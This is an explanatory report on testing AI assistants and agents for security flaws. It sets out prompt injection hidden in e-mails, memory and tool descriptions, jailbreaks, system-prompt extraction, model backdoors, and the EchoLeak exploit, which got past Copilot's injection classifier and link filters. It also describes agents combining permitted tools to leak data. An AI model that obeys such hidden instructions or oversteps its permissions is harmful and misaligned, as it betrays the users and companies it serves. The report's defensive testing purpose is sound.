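# Tools for AI red-teaming and vulnerability testing, and the flaws organisations miss without them

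## What ordinary security testing looks for, and how an AI system differs

AI red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system, with permission, to find out how it fails. The practice has spread as organisations connect language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to their mail, files and business software. A model connected this way is called an agent, because it can act as well as answer. Security teams already have many testing tools, but most were designed for programs whose behaviour engineers had written line by line. Newer tools test behaviour that nobody wrote this way. Some send large numbers of hostile prompts to a model and count the successes, some inspect the files that hold trained models, and others put an agent to work in a simulated office and record how it handles a malicious e-mail. Ordinary tests already catch a good deal,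 and how much the newer tools add depends on what those tests miss.

### The conventional tests

In May 2021 a US executive order asked for minimum standards for testing software. It named static and dynamic analysis, software composition tools and penetration testing among the methods to consider. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, responded with *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), which remains a fair guide to what each method examines and the findings it produces.

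Static analysis examines program code for known patterns of weakness without running it. The simplest analysers search for any use of a function that programmers ought to avoid. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes more elaborate ones, such as Semgrep, which compares source code with a set of rules, and CodeQL, which loads the code into a database and traces how data moves between functions. Each finding identifies a line of code that matches a rule. It is only a warning, because the analyser usually cannot tell whether anyone could exploit the weakness. The rules also mostly miss absent authorisation checks and errors in business logic. On a benchmark whose flaws seldom match a pattern, two common analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

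Dynamic testing runs the application, feeds it inputs and examines the outputs. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and checks for little more than crashes. A web application scanner fills in forms and presses buttons, then checks the responses for signs of trouble, such as the name of an internal database table in an error message. Each finding is an input that reproducibly causes a failure, so developers can keep that input and replay it after every later change to confirm that the bug has not come back. Black and colleagues report that dynamic testing produces few, if any, false alarms.

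Dependency scanning, also called software composition analysis, lists the outside libraries that a program includes and compares them with databases of reported flaws, such as NIST's National Vulnerability Database. The scanner flags versions with known vulnerabilities. It reports nothing about a library that has no entry in the database, even if that library has serious flaws.

A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt by security testers to break into a system and report its flaws. The testers use all the tools above, but they decide what to try and can combine small weaknesses that no single tool would report. They give the owner the steps they used to get past a security feature, in enough detail to repeat them. Because the method has no fixed list of rules, its coverage of an AI system depends on the contract and on what the testers know about such systems.

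### A company assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads e-mail, searches internal files and sends messages. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's own testing, uses a similar example, a copilot that summarises a user's e-mail.

An employee asks the company's AI assistant what a supplier said about the March invoice and tells it to send a reply. Ordinary software, the prompt-building code, assembles one long text. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions to the assistant, followed by the employee's request, a description of the available tools and any e-mails and files that a search has found. (Engineers call using search to supply the model with material for its answer retrieval-augmented generation.) The model receives the whole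 text and returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it returns a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the reply has been sent.

| Part | What it is in the assistant | What conventional tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that turns text into answers and tool requests | Dynamic tests can send it inputs, but they check for crashes and error messages, not for what an answer means |
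| Prompt-building code | The software that joins instructions, request and retrieved text | Static analysis covers all of it |
| Retrieved documents | E-mails and files that arrive while the assistant is working | Static analysis covers none of it, because the text is not in the code |
| Tools | Functions that search files, read mail and send messages | Static, dynamic and dependency tests all apply |
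| Permissions | The mailboxes, folders and recipients within the tools' reach | Penetration testers can examine them; code analysis largely passes them by |
| Model file | The stored file from which the software loads the model | Dependency scanning covers the library that loads it, not the learned numbers inside |

The gaps follow from what the methods are for. In 2021, Black and colleagues defined software as executable programs and left configuration files and permissions out of their scope, though they called both vital. They also listed machine-learning code among the things that need specialised testing, without discussing it further. Vendors have since had five years to add rules for AI libraries, and many analysers let users write their own. But such rules still describe code, and three properties of the assistant make its worst failures hard to express that way.

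### Instructions and data arrive as one text

A security engineer would naturally compare this to SQL injection. Programs query databases in SQL, and if a program pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL that the database will execute. Static analysers are good at spotting this flaw because the pasting is visible in the code. Parameterised queries prevent it completely by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the text can never become a command.

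Language models have no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from the text it has been given. The assistant's prompt-building code therefore pastes a stranger's e-mail in among the company's instructions, which a database programmer must never do. The code has to do this because the assistant's job is to read the e-mail. An analyser rule against the practice would correctly flag every application of this kind, but the warnings would be useless.

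Prompt injection exploits this. It is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's glossary and classification of attacks on AI, attributes the weakness to joining untrusted input to a prompt written by somebody more trusted. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. An employee might type a request that gets the assistant to disregard the company's standing instructions and search folders it should leave alone. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, without using the assistant. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text telling a recruiter's screening system to approve it. For the company assistant, the obvious place to hide instructions is an e-mail, because anyone can send one, and the victim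 is then the employee who asked an innocent question.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as working malware. Prompt injection usually makes an application act against the purposes of the company that built it, and may involve only requests that a model would ordinarily accept, such as forwarding a file.

Developers can make injections less likely to succeed by marking retrieved text as data, or by training models to give the company's instructions priority. David C doubts that such measures will ever eliminate the problem and recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider may trick into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. In practice, this means that an assistant handling a stranger's e-mail should have no more permissions than the stranger has.

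### No faulty line, and no fixed result

Suppose a supplier's e-mail contains a hidden request for the company's price list, and the assistant finds the list and sends it. The search tool returned a file the employee was allowed to open, and the mail tool delivered a message to a valid address. A programmer who reviewed the code for both tools would find nothing to correct. The cause, insofar as it has a location, is in the billions of numbers that make up the model.

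The company did make a mistake by letting the assistant send mail to outsiders without asking anyone. Threat modelling, the design-stage exercise listed first in Black and colleagues, might well have caught it. But deciding whether to allow this means judging how much to trust the model, and to do that sensibly the company needs to know how often the model follows instructions from strangers, which it can't learn from reading the code.

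Some failures need no attacker. The assistant might misreport a contract clause to an employee who asked about it in good faith. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this is why their team acts as ordinary users as well as hostile ones. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes much of the standard guidance on application security, also includes invented facts, bias and toxic output in the scope of testing in its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). A database of vulnerable software versions would not list these failures.

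The same prompt can also yield different answers, because a model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and the software normally draws one at random. Setting the randomness (the "temperature") to zero does not always prevent this. Lunghi and colleagues got identical outputs from a model they ran on their own machine, but the models they reached through providers' online interfaces varied even at zero, and they ran each of those experiments three times and averaged the results. Conventional software also has erratic bugs, particularly where several processes run at once, but these are a marginal problem in testing, whereas variation is part of how a model normally works.

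If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose an e-mail gets the assistant to leak a file 2% of the time. A tester who tries it once will almost certainly record a pass. Even with 50 tries, there is a 36% chance of seeing no leak, and it takes about 150 to reduce that to 5%. An attacker can e-mail every employee every day. *AI security testing*, in OWASP's online guide to AI security, therefore recommends that testers report how often an attack reproduces instead of a single pass or fail, and that they test with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system. Fixes also need repeated tests, because one clean run is weak evidence that a fix worked.

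### Red-teaming and penetration testing

The "red" in red-teaming comes from Prussian army war games, which from 1812 used blue pieces for the army's own forces and red for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from there through Cold War simulations to the US National Security Agency, which used red teams to assess classified systems in the 1980s, and then to AI. By its account, few people outside military and security circles knew the term before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

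A penetration test and an AI red-teaming exercise can use the same people and even the same attack, but they differ in what counts as success. Penetration testers try to defeat a security feature, for example by stealing the administrator's password, and everyone can agree afterwards whether they succeeded. AI red-teamers look for any way the system misbehaves, so a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice is a finding even though nobody has broken into anything. They must often also argue about what qualifies as misbehaviour.

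In practice, the two kinds of testing overlap. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that organisations use "AI red-teaming" for everything from security assessments that include penetration testing to evaluations of the AI features alone. Their team, which Microsoft set up in 2018, began mostly with conventional vulnerabilities and attacks on older kinds of machine learning. By October 2024 it had tested more than 100 products for both security flaws and harmful content. OWASP distinguishes conventional penetration testing from AI security testing, but it also describes penetration tests for agents that begin with prompt injection. To judge a claim that a product "has been red-teamed", a reader therefore needs to know what the testers were allowed to test.

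Majumdar and colleagues have a more basic complaint. Red-teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone carried it out, and they argue that AI companies have reduced it to a search for flaws in finished models. They have a point, and it shows a limit of every tool of this kind. Software can try ten thousand hostile e-mails on the company assistant, but people need to decide, preferably early on, whether the assistant should be able to send e-mail at all.

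AI red-teaming does not replace ordinary security testing. OWASP's overview of AI red-teaming products for the second quarter of 2026 introduced traditional application security practices as "no longer sufficient", but did not call them unnecessary. The assistant may reach its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is an ordinary program, so it can have flaws such as SQL injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that testers who ignore the databases, input filters and cloud services around a model will probably miss important weaknesses.

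### Testing AI and testing with AI

"AI security testing" can also mean using AI to test other software. The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released in December 2025, has separate focus areas for securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) does not clearly separate testing AI applications from testing with AI. Its title suggests the first, but its abstract is about using AI and automation to simulate attacks on organisations in general. The body moves between the two, from ransomware and supply-chain compromises to the testing of a hypothetical banking chatbot.

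AI can be the target of a security test, the tool used to run it, or both. It is both when a language model writes attacks on the company's AI assistant. If the model instead looks for bugs in the payroll system, AI is only the tool, and the company learns nothing about its assistant. In the experiments of Lunghi and colleagues AI is neither, since they run conventional analysers over ordinary programs written by a language model. Survey figures need to be read with the same distinction in mind, because a firm can truthfully say it uses AI in its security testing without ever having tested the AI that reads its mail.

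## The classes of flaw that standard tools overlook

The company's mail assistant can fail in roughly eight ways, and conventional tools detect some much better than others. They are quite good at finding software that runs a model's output without checking it, but close to useless for predicting whether the model will obey a sentence in a stranger's e-mail. Real attacks tend to combine several of these flaws, so a team that tests for one class at a time may miss them.

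### Injected instructions and jailbreaks

If an AI assistant follows a request hidden in a supplier's e-mail, the fault lies in how the model handled the text, which no conventional tool examines. The mail gateway finds no malicious attachments or known bad links, static analysis finds no faulty line of code, and a web scanner receives a fluent answer with nothing to flag.

A prompt scanner tests for the direct form of the attack by sending a model many adversarial prompts and reporting which succeed. To test for the indirect form, testers have to put hostile text where the assistant will come across it, such as in a mailbox or shared folder, and record what the assistant does while working on an innocent request. Tools that run agents through simulated tasks do this. Instructions can also be hidden in images, audio and video, which a scanner that sends only typed prompts would miss. Invicti,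 a company that sells application scanners, describes this route as increasingly viable and mostly undefended.

In a jailbreak, the user wants the bad output. For example, an employee might coax the assistant into writing a threatening letter to a debtor. By conventional measures the application has worked, because it received a request and returned text. Whether the letter is a flaw depends on what the company allows its assistant to write, and a web scanner contains no such policy. Prompt scanners do test for jailbreaks, but someone must first decide which answers are unacceptable.

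OWASP puts prompt injection first in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, whose current edition dates from August 2026. That edition was the first to compare the experts' ranking with a large collection of real incidents, which included fewer prompt injections than the top ranking would suggest. According to Invicti, OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that organisations already work hard to stop such attacks. That may be right, but the count would also be low if successful injections were rare or victims seldom noticed them, so prompt injection's first place rests mainly on expert judgement.

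### Disclosure of private data and system instructions

The assistant can also reveal confidential information to someone who simply asks for it. Suppose the IT department connected the search tool through an administrator's account. An employee asks about pay bands, the tool returns a spreadsheet of everyone's salary, and the assistant summarises it. A web scanner would miss this because the summary contains no error message. The same summary would be a correct answer for the head of payroll, so no tool can detect the leak without information about who asked. Penetration testers can find this flaw by logging in as two employees with different access rights, asking the same questions and comparing the answers.

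The system prompt can leak too. OWASP listed this as "system prompt leakage" in 2025 and renamed it "hidden context exposure" in 2026. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new name covers any context not meant for users that an attacker can read back. In the company assistant, that would include its tool descriptions. Prompt scanners send many differently worded requests for the hidden text and check whether passages of it appear in the answers.

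Standard tools help with the worst version of this flaw, in which a developer has put a password or access key in the system prompt. Secret scanners search code for strings that look like credentials, so they will usually find one if the prompt is stored with the code, but they will miss it if the prompt is in a database or a supplier's web console. Once the credential is removed, a leaked prompt may reveal little more than the company's rules about tone.

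### Unsafe use of model output

Suppose the company adds a feature that answers questions about orders by having the model write a database query, which a script then runs. Or suppose a web page renders any HTML in the assistant's summaries. In either case, if the model's text includes a harmful command, the surrounding software will carry it out.

Conventional tools do best on this flaw because it is in the code. An analyser such as CodeQL can trace the model's reply from the function that receives it to the function that executes it, but only if its rules treat the reply as untrusted. Rules written for websites typically start the trace at form fields and web addresses, and a reply from the company's own model can easily be mistaken for internal data. A web scanner enters a harmless fragment of script in the chat box and checks whether the page runs it. If the model paraphrases the fragment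 or leaves it out, the scanner records a pass, even though the page would have run the script if the model had repeated it. Analysers with rules for AI libraries address the first problem, and prompt scanners that try to make the model produce active content, such as scripts, address the second.

"Improper output handling" fell to tenth place in OWASP's 2026 list. It remains a concern for anyone whose agent writes and runs code, because OWASP's separate list for agents, reproduced in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, includes unexpected code execution.

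### Excessive permissions and misuse of tools

The assistant needs to read mail and draft replies. Suppose it can also delete mailboxes because it uses an administrator's account, which was the quickest way to get the demonstration working. The code that deletes a mailbox is correct and the permission is valid. A scanner for cloud settings can flag the account as unusually powerful, but it can't detect that the assistant never needs to delete anything.

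Even with narrower permissions, an agent can combine two permitted actions, such as finding the price list and sending it, to produce a forbidden result. A scanner that reads the agent's settings can show that one tool reads private data and another sends data outside. To learn whether the agent would misuse the two together, testers have to run it on simulated tasks and examine the whole sequence of actions.

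OWASP calls this class "excessive agency" and moved it up to third place in 2026. In the OWASP (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity said that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity sells security for agents, so he has a commercial interest, but his claim still gives excessive agency stronger support than prompt injection has.

Traditional precautions work well here. NIST's request for information on agent security (Federal Register, 2026) mentions least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its job requires, and zero trust, which means checking every request, even from inside the network. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes traditional security as "obsolete", which is a serious overstatement. OWASP's list for agents extends least privilege with a principle of "least agency", which Aikido,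 a security company, summarises as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. For example, an assistant might have permission to send mail but need a person's approval for each message.

### Poisoned documents, memory and tool descriptions

A hostile e-mail affects the people whose questions lead the assistant to it. The harm spreads if the text is somewhere the assistant reads often, such as a wiki page on expenses. Many assistants also keep notes between conversations, so a false note can shape an answer days later. Invicti points out that an injection in stored memory or in a searchable collection affects every later session that reads from it. A test that starts with a fresh assistant each time will therefore miss these later effects.

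Poisoned text can cause harm without containing an instruction. A forged document that lists a new bank account for a supplier can redirect a payment if the assistant quotes it to the person paying the invoice. A filter that searches retrieved text for commands would miss it.

The search system is another weak point. It often stores passages as embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. OWASP has a category for weaknesses in this kind of storage. For instance, if two departments share one collection without proper access controls, a search by one can return the other's passages.

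Tool descriptions are easy to overlook. An MCP server supplies a short description of each tool so that the model can decide when to use it, and an outside supplier could put instructions for the model in that text. A dependency scanner would check the server's version for known flaws but would not check the descriptions. The supplier could also change a description after the security team had approved it. Some specialised scanners read the descriptions and compare them with earlier copies. To test documents and memory, testers can plant material in a simulated office and see how the agent responds.

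Ordinary access control is usually underrated in this area. If only three people can edit the expenses page, an outsider has to compromise one of them before they can edit it.

### Tampered models and training data

A company that runs a model itself has to trust a large file that somebody else made. Some file formats can contain code that runs when software loads the model. A dependency scanner never opens the file, but a model-file scanner checks it for such code. Neither will find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, because a backdoor can consist entirely of learned numbers. Testers have to look for backdoors in the model's behaviour or its training data.

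Checksums and digital signatures, the usual ways to verify a download, can confirm that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher's own copy is clean. Training data needs similar care. If a company fine-tunes a model on its old correspondence, everyone who has written to it has contributed to the training set.

### Altered inputs, leaked training data and copied models

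Researchers were attacking machine-learning systems long before chatbots became popular, and their methods still work on the simpler models around an assistant. If the company has a model that reads scanned invoices, for example, an attacker could alter an image slightly so that the model reads a different figure from the one a person sees. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion and mention altered images that made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. An altered invoice is still a valid image file, so conventional input checks accept it, and a fuzzer would detect it only if it crashed the program.

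Attackers can also use ordinary-looking questions to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, recover passages of that data, or collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. These questions look like normal traffic to a web scanner, although conventional limits on the number of requests slow the attacks down. If a company rents its model, copying is mainly the provider's problem, but a model trained on the company's own letters could reveal them to anyone allowed to use it. Some specialised software libraries generate altered inputs and measure how often they succeed, while others estimate how much a model reveals about its training data.

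### Runaway cost

An agent can run up a large bill without anyone breaking in. After each tool call, the model rereads the text accumulated so far. If that text starts at *b* tokens and grows by *k* at each step, the model reads *nb* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. With *b* = 2,000 and *k* = 1,000, a ten-step task uses 65,000 tokens and a hundred-step task uses 5.15 million, about 79 times as many. Providers often charge less for text that the model has recently processed, but the cost still grows much faster than the number of steps.

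An AI assistant might take a hundred steps on a single request from an employee. This could happen by accident, if a tool keeps returning the same error and the model keeps retrying, or because an e-mail asked for endless work. Load-testing tools measure how many requests a server can handle, and ordinary rate limits also count requests, so both can miss the problem when the employee has made only one. Testers need to run whole tasks and record the steps, tokens and money each one uses.

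The remedies are conventional: a cap on steps, a time limit and a spending alert. OWASP calls the flaw "unbounded consumption" and ranked it tenth in 2025 and sixth in 2026.

### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how these classes combine. Copilot, like the imaginary company assistant, reads a user's e-mail and files and answers questions about them. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal confidential data by sending an employee a single e-mail. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how, when the employee later asked an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the e-mail, follow the instructions hidden in it, and pass internal information to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything. Any message or file that Copilot could read on the employee's behalf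 was potentially exposed.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

Ordinary checks had little to detect. The e-mail was plain text that read like business correspondence, with no malware attached, so a spam filter would probably have delivered it. Copilot had permission to read the files it read. Because the product runs on Microsoft's servers, customers could not inspect its code, and a vulnerability scanner on their own machines had no installed version to compare with a database. The flaw's public record, as GCVE reproduces it, is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service". It also lists EchoLeak under a general class for injection flaws, which would give a tester few clues about what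 to try.

Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this sort. Copilot had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from its answers, and a browser policy that limited where those answers could load content from. The researchers got past all three, so specialised defences failed along with the ordinary ones. But Reddy and Gujral match the last technical step in the chain to server-side request forgery, a well-known web flaw in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request on their behalf. A conventional penetration test might have found that flaw, but it probably wouldn't have revealed how a stranger could exploit it by e-mail.

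Aim Security reported the problem privately. Microsoft began work on it in the spring and completed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. The details became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to block outside messages from Copilot in certain contexts. Blocking these messages addresses the cause more directly, but an assistant that can't read suppliers' e-mails is less useful.

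Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection was used to steal data from a working product, although the only people known to have done it were the researchers. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. An attacker could also exploit that flaw with an e-mail to collect private data, but only if the user clicked a link. EchoLeak was new in 2025 because it required no action from the victim.

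Later the same year, researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attack sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring software on a company's own computers might have recorded nothing, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025.

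### How the published lists divide the field

OWASP, MITRE and NIST all classify these flaws, but for different purposes. OWASP ranks risks so that developers know which to address first. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues what attackers do at each stage of an attack. NIST sorts attacks by the property they violate, such as privacy or availability, and tries to standardise the terminology.

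OWASP's 2026 list of flaws in language-model applications kept all ten categories from 2025, but renamed one and reordered eight. Its list for agentic applications, published in December 2025, adds flaws that arise only when software acts for people or works with other software, such as insecure communication between agents or people trusting an agent's recommendation too much.

The nearest categories line up with the eight classes roughly as follows. The numbers are OWASP's 2026 ranks.

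| Class of flaw | OWASP, language-model applications | OWASP, agentic applications | NIST, 2025 taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions and jailbreaks | Prompt injection (1) | Agent goal hijack | Prompt injection, direct and indirect |
| Disclosure of data or instructions | Sensitive information disclosure (2); hidden context exposure (8) | No separate category | Prompt extraction; leaking information from user interactions |
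| Unsafe use of output | Improper output handling (10) | Unexpected code execution | No separate category |
| Excessive permissions, misuse of tools | Excessive agency (3) | Tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse | Compromising connected resources |
| Poisoned documents, memory or tool descriptions | Vector and embedding weaknesses (9) | Memory and context poisoning | Indirect prompt injection |
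| Tampered models and training data | Supply chain (4); data and model poisoning (5) | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Data, model and backdoor poisoning |
| Altered inputs, leaked training data, copied models | Partly under sensitive information disclosure (2) | No separate category | Evasion; membership inference; model extraction |
| Runaway cost | Unbounded consumption (6) | No separate category | Energy-latency attacks |

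The remaining OWASP category for language models is misinformation. Vassilev and colleagues leave accidental inaccuracy out of NIST's taxonomy because it involves no attacker. If an assistant misreports a contract clause to an honest employee, OWASP therefore counts this as a flaw, but NIST's taxonomy does not cover it.

The NIST taxonomy also lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, because a hidden instruction can stop an assistant from working, corrupt its answers or make it leak private data. EchoLeak would count as a privacy compromise. The latest final edition dates from March 2025. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. The draft uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where the earlier edition used "AI", which matters when searching for it. Comments are open until 18 December.

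MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS, has no column in the table because it lists attack techniques rather than flaws. It groups them by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage. An EchoLeak entry would list the steps from the e-mail arriving to the data leaving. This helps defenders find the step at which an attack is easiest to stop. In February 2026 MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) used ATLAS to study OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and identified the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers relied on.

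ATLAS also grades the evidence behind each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique as one that has worked in a research or academic setting. The next grade, "demonstrated", means the technique has worked against a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. Neither OWASP's ranks nor NIST's headings give a tester this information.

The ATLAS catalogue is growing fast. The September 2025 version had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 and 56 for November. EC-Council, a training organisation, gives a more recent figure of 170 techniques, which appears to include sub-techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now publishes updates every month, so a test plan based on ATLAS ought to state which version it used.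 The boundary between AI security and conventional security is also shifting. In October 2026 MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, its much older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that each of these schemes covers only part of the field. Cisco was introducing its own framework, but the table largely supports the criticism. NIST has no heading for software that runs a model's output without checking it, and neither OWASP list has one for altered images. A supplier that advertises full coverage of the OWASP Top 10 may have sent only a few prompts for each category, and may never have tested the invoice reader with an altered scan.

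## Scanning an agent's code and settings

Static analysis, which is also used on ordinary software, can find some of an agent's flaws in its code or settings before the agent runs. In tests published in 2026, general-purpose analysers missed most of these flaws, largely because they lacked suitable rules. Specialised scanners found many more, but some also raised so many false alarms that the real flaws were hard to pick out.

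### From a source to a dangerous operation

Suppose the company's assistant has a tool that converts attachments to PDF by running a command that includes the file's name. An analyser that uses taint analysis first marks the sources, which are values an outsider may control, such as that name. It also has a list of sinks, operations that can do damage if they receive a hostile value, such as running a command or deleting a file. It follows each value from a source through the program and reports a finding if the value reaches a sink and nothing on the way checks or cleans it.

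The route matters because agents contain many sinks, and the presence of one is weak evidence of a flaw. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives the example of three tools that all run a command. One passes the agent's input straight to the command, another replaces the input with a fixed value first, and a third accepts only values on an approved list. A search for command execution would flag all three, although only the first uses the input unchecked.

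Cui's analyser found 23,866 sensitive operations across 67 open-source agent projects. It traced an input to 41% of them and detected signs of a safeguard for 13%. Cui also reproduced 22 behaviours by running the code. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards contained the other 20.

### What an agent-aware scanner adds

Agent Audit, an open-source scanner for Python agents, appeared in March 2026. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) explains that the scanner treats a model's reply as an untrusted source, which rules written for websites usually do not.

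The scanner also looks for tool functions, which are the ones a model is allowed to call. Programmers normally label these in the code, and Agent Audit recognises 12 styles of label. Because the model chooses what to pass to a tool, a dangerous operation is more worrying inside a tool function than elsewhere. Agent Audit therefore gives such a finding a starting confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary function. If it finds a safeguard, it multiplies the score by 0.2, and it suppresses findings that score below 0.30. It accepts a check on the value's type as a safeguard, but hostile text can pass a check that only confirms the value is text, so this discount could hide a real flaw.

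Agent Audit flags code that inserts a user's words into the system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions. This check is narrower than a rule against putting any untrusted text in a prompt.

Finally, Agent Audit reads MCP settings files as structured data. These files list the servers an agent connects to and the folders and credentials each one receives. Agent Audit supports nine formats and can flag a server that has access to too many folders, comes from an unverified source or runs without a sandbox. A separate command connects to a live server and reads its tool descriptions without running the tools. It checks for hidden instructions and for tool names suspiciously similar to those on another server.

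### Recall and precision

Zhang, Nian and Zhao tested Agent Audit on 22 code samples containing 42 known flaws. They compared it with Semgrep and with Bandit, a free analyser for Python.

| Tool | Found | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 | 23.8% | 100% |
| Bandit | 11 | 26 | 0 | 29.7% | 100% |

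Recall is the share of real flaws that a tool finds, which is 40/42 for Agent Audit. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are real flaws, which is 40/46 for Agent Audit. Semgrep had perfect precision because all ten of its reports were correct, but a developer who relied on it would have missed three-quarters of the flaws.

Bandit's row counts only 37 of the 42 flaws. Its published recall of 29.7% is 11 out of 37, and the paper does not explain why the other five flaws are missing. If Bandit missed those five as well, its recall was 11 out of 42, or 26.2%.

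The mix of flaws matters more, because two types account for 21 of Semgrep's 32 misses. Of the 42 flaws, 12 were exposed credentials and ten were faults in MCP settings. Semgrep found one of the credentials and none of the settings faults. The comparison didn't include an ordinary secret scanner, so a company that already uses one would probably gain less from Agent Audit than the table suggests.

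The test is also small, and the scanner's developers built it themselves. Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, and in JavaScript and TypeScript it does little more than match text patterns. A test with more flaws that span several functions, or more flaws in JavaScript or TypeScript code, would have lowered its score.

Precision also depends on how much harmless code surrounds the flaws. A scanner might catch nine flaws in ten and wrongly flag 1% of harmless operations. On a test set with 10 flaws and 100 harmless operations, it would make nine correct reports and one false one, for a precision of 90%. In a real project with 10 flaws and 10,000 harmless operations, the same scanner would make nine correct reports and 100 false ones, for a precision of about 8%.

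### ClawAudit on a live project

ClawAudit, published in June 2026, shows how large this drop can be. It adds rules to Semgrep and CodeQL for agents like OpenClaw that run on a user's own computer. OpenClaw has an unusually rich public record, with 602 security advisories between the end of January and the middle of May 2026. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues recovered the vulnerable code for 446 of these and named the collection OpenClawBench. They wrote ClawAudit's rules from the 229 advisories published before 1 April, then tested the rules once on the 217 that came later.

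The new rules raised Semgrep's recall on those 217 advisories from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. Without the new rules, the two analysers together found 31.3% of the advisories.

Real advisories are better evidence than flaws chosen by a scanner's makers, and splitting them by date guards against rules that only match old bugs. But all the advisories come from one project, whose developers are likely to reuse names and habits from one month to the next, and many of the rules rely on variable and helper-function names. The team expects the rules to work on similar agents but has not tested this.

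The scoring was also generous. A tool got credit for an advisory if it flagged anything in a file that the fix later changed, even a harmless line. This favours rules that produce many findings, as ClawAudit's do. On the full OpenClaw code in June, about 16,400 files, ClawAudit's rules produced 3,473 findings in Semgrep and 3,756 in CodeQL. CodeQL's standard queries produced 216, though 21 of the 104, including the one for command injection, failed to finish within four hours.

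A reviewer checked 25 findings from each analyser and judged three of each 25 correct, a precision of 12%. A finding counted as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule described, even if nobody had shown that an attacker could exploit it. The sample was spread across the rules, and the rules that produced the most findings contributed no correct ones, so precision over the whole list could be lower. At five minutes per finding, one person would need about 290 hours to sort the Semgrep list.

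All six correct findings came from narrow rules, such as one that checks whether a sandbox is off by default. A team could start with those and run the broad rules only in occasional audits, though this would lower recall somewhat.

The rules worked best on flaws that follow a recognisable pattern in the code. For example, a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, can lead a tool out of the folder it should stay in. Standard Semgrep found none of the 15 advisories of this kind in the full collection, and the new rules found 13. They did much worse on incomplete blocklists, finding half of them at best. The code for a list with a missing entry looks like the code for a complete one, so an analyser would need information about what the list was supposed to contain.

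### Ordinary faults in unfamiliar places

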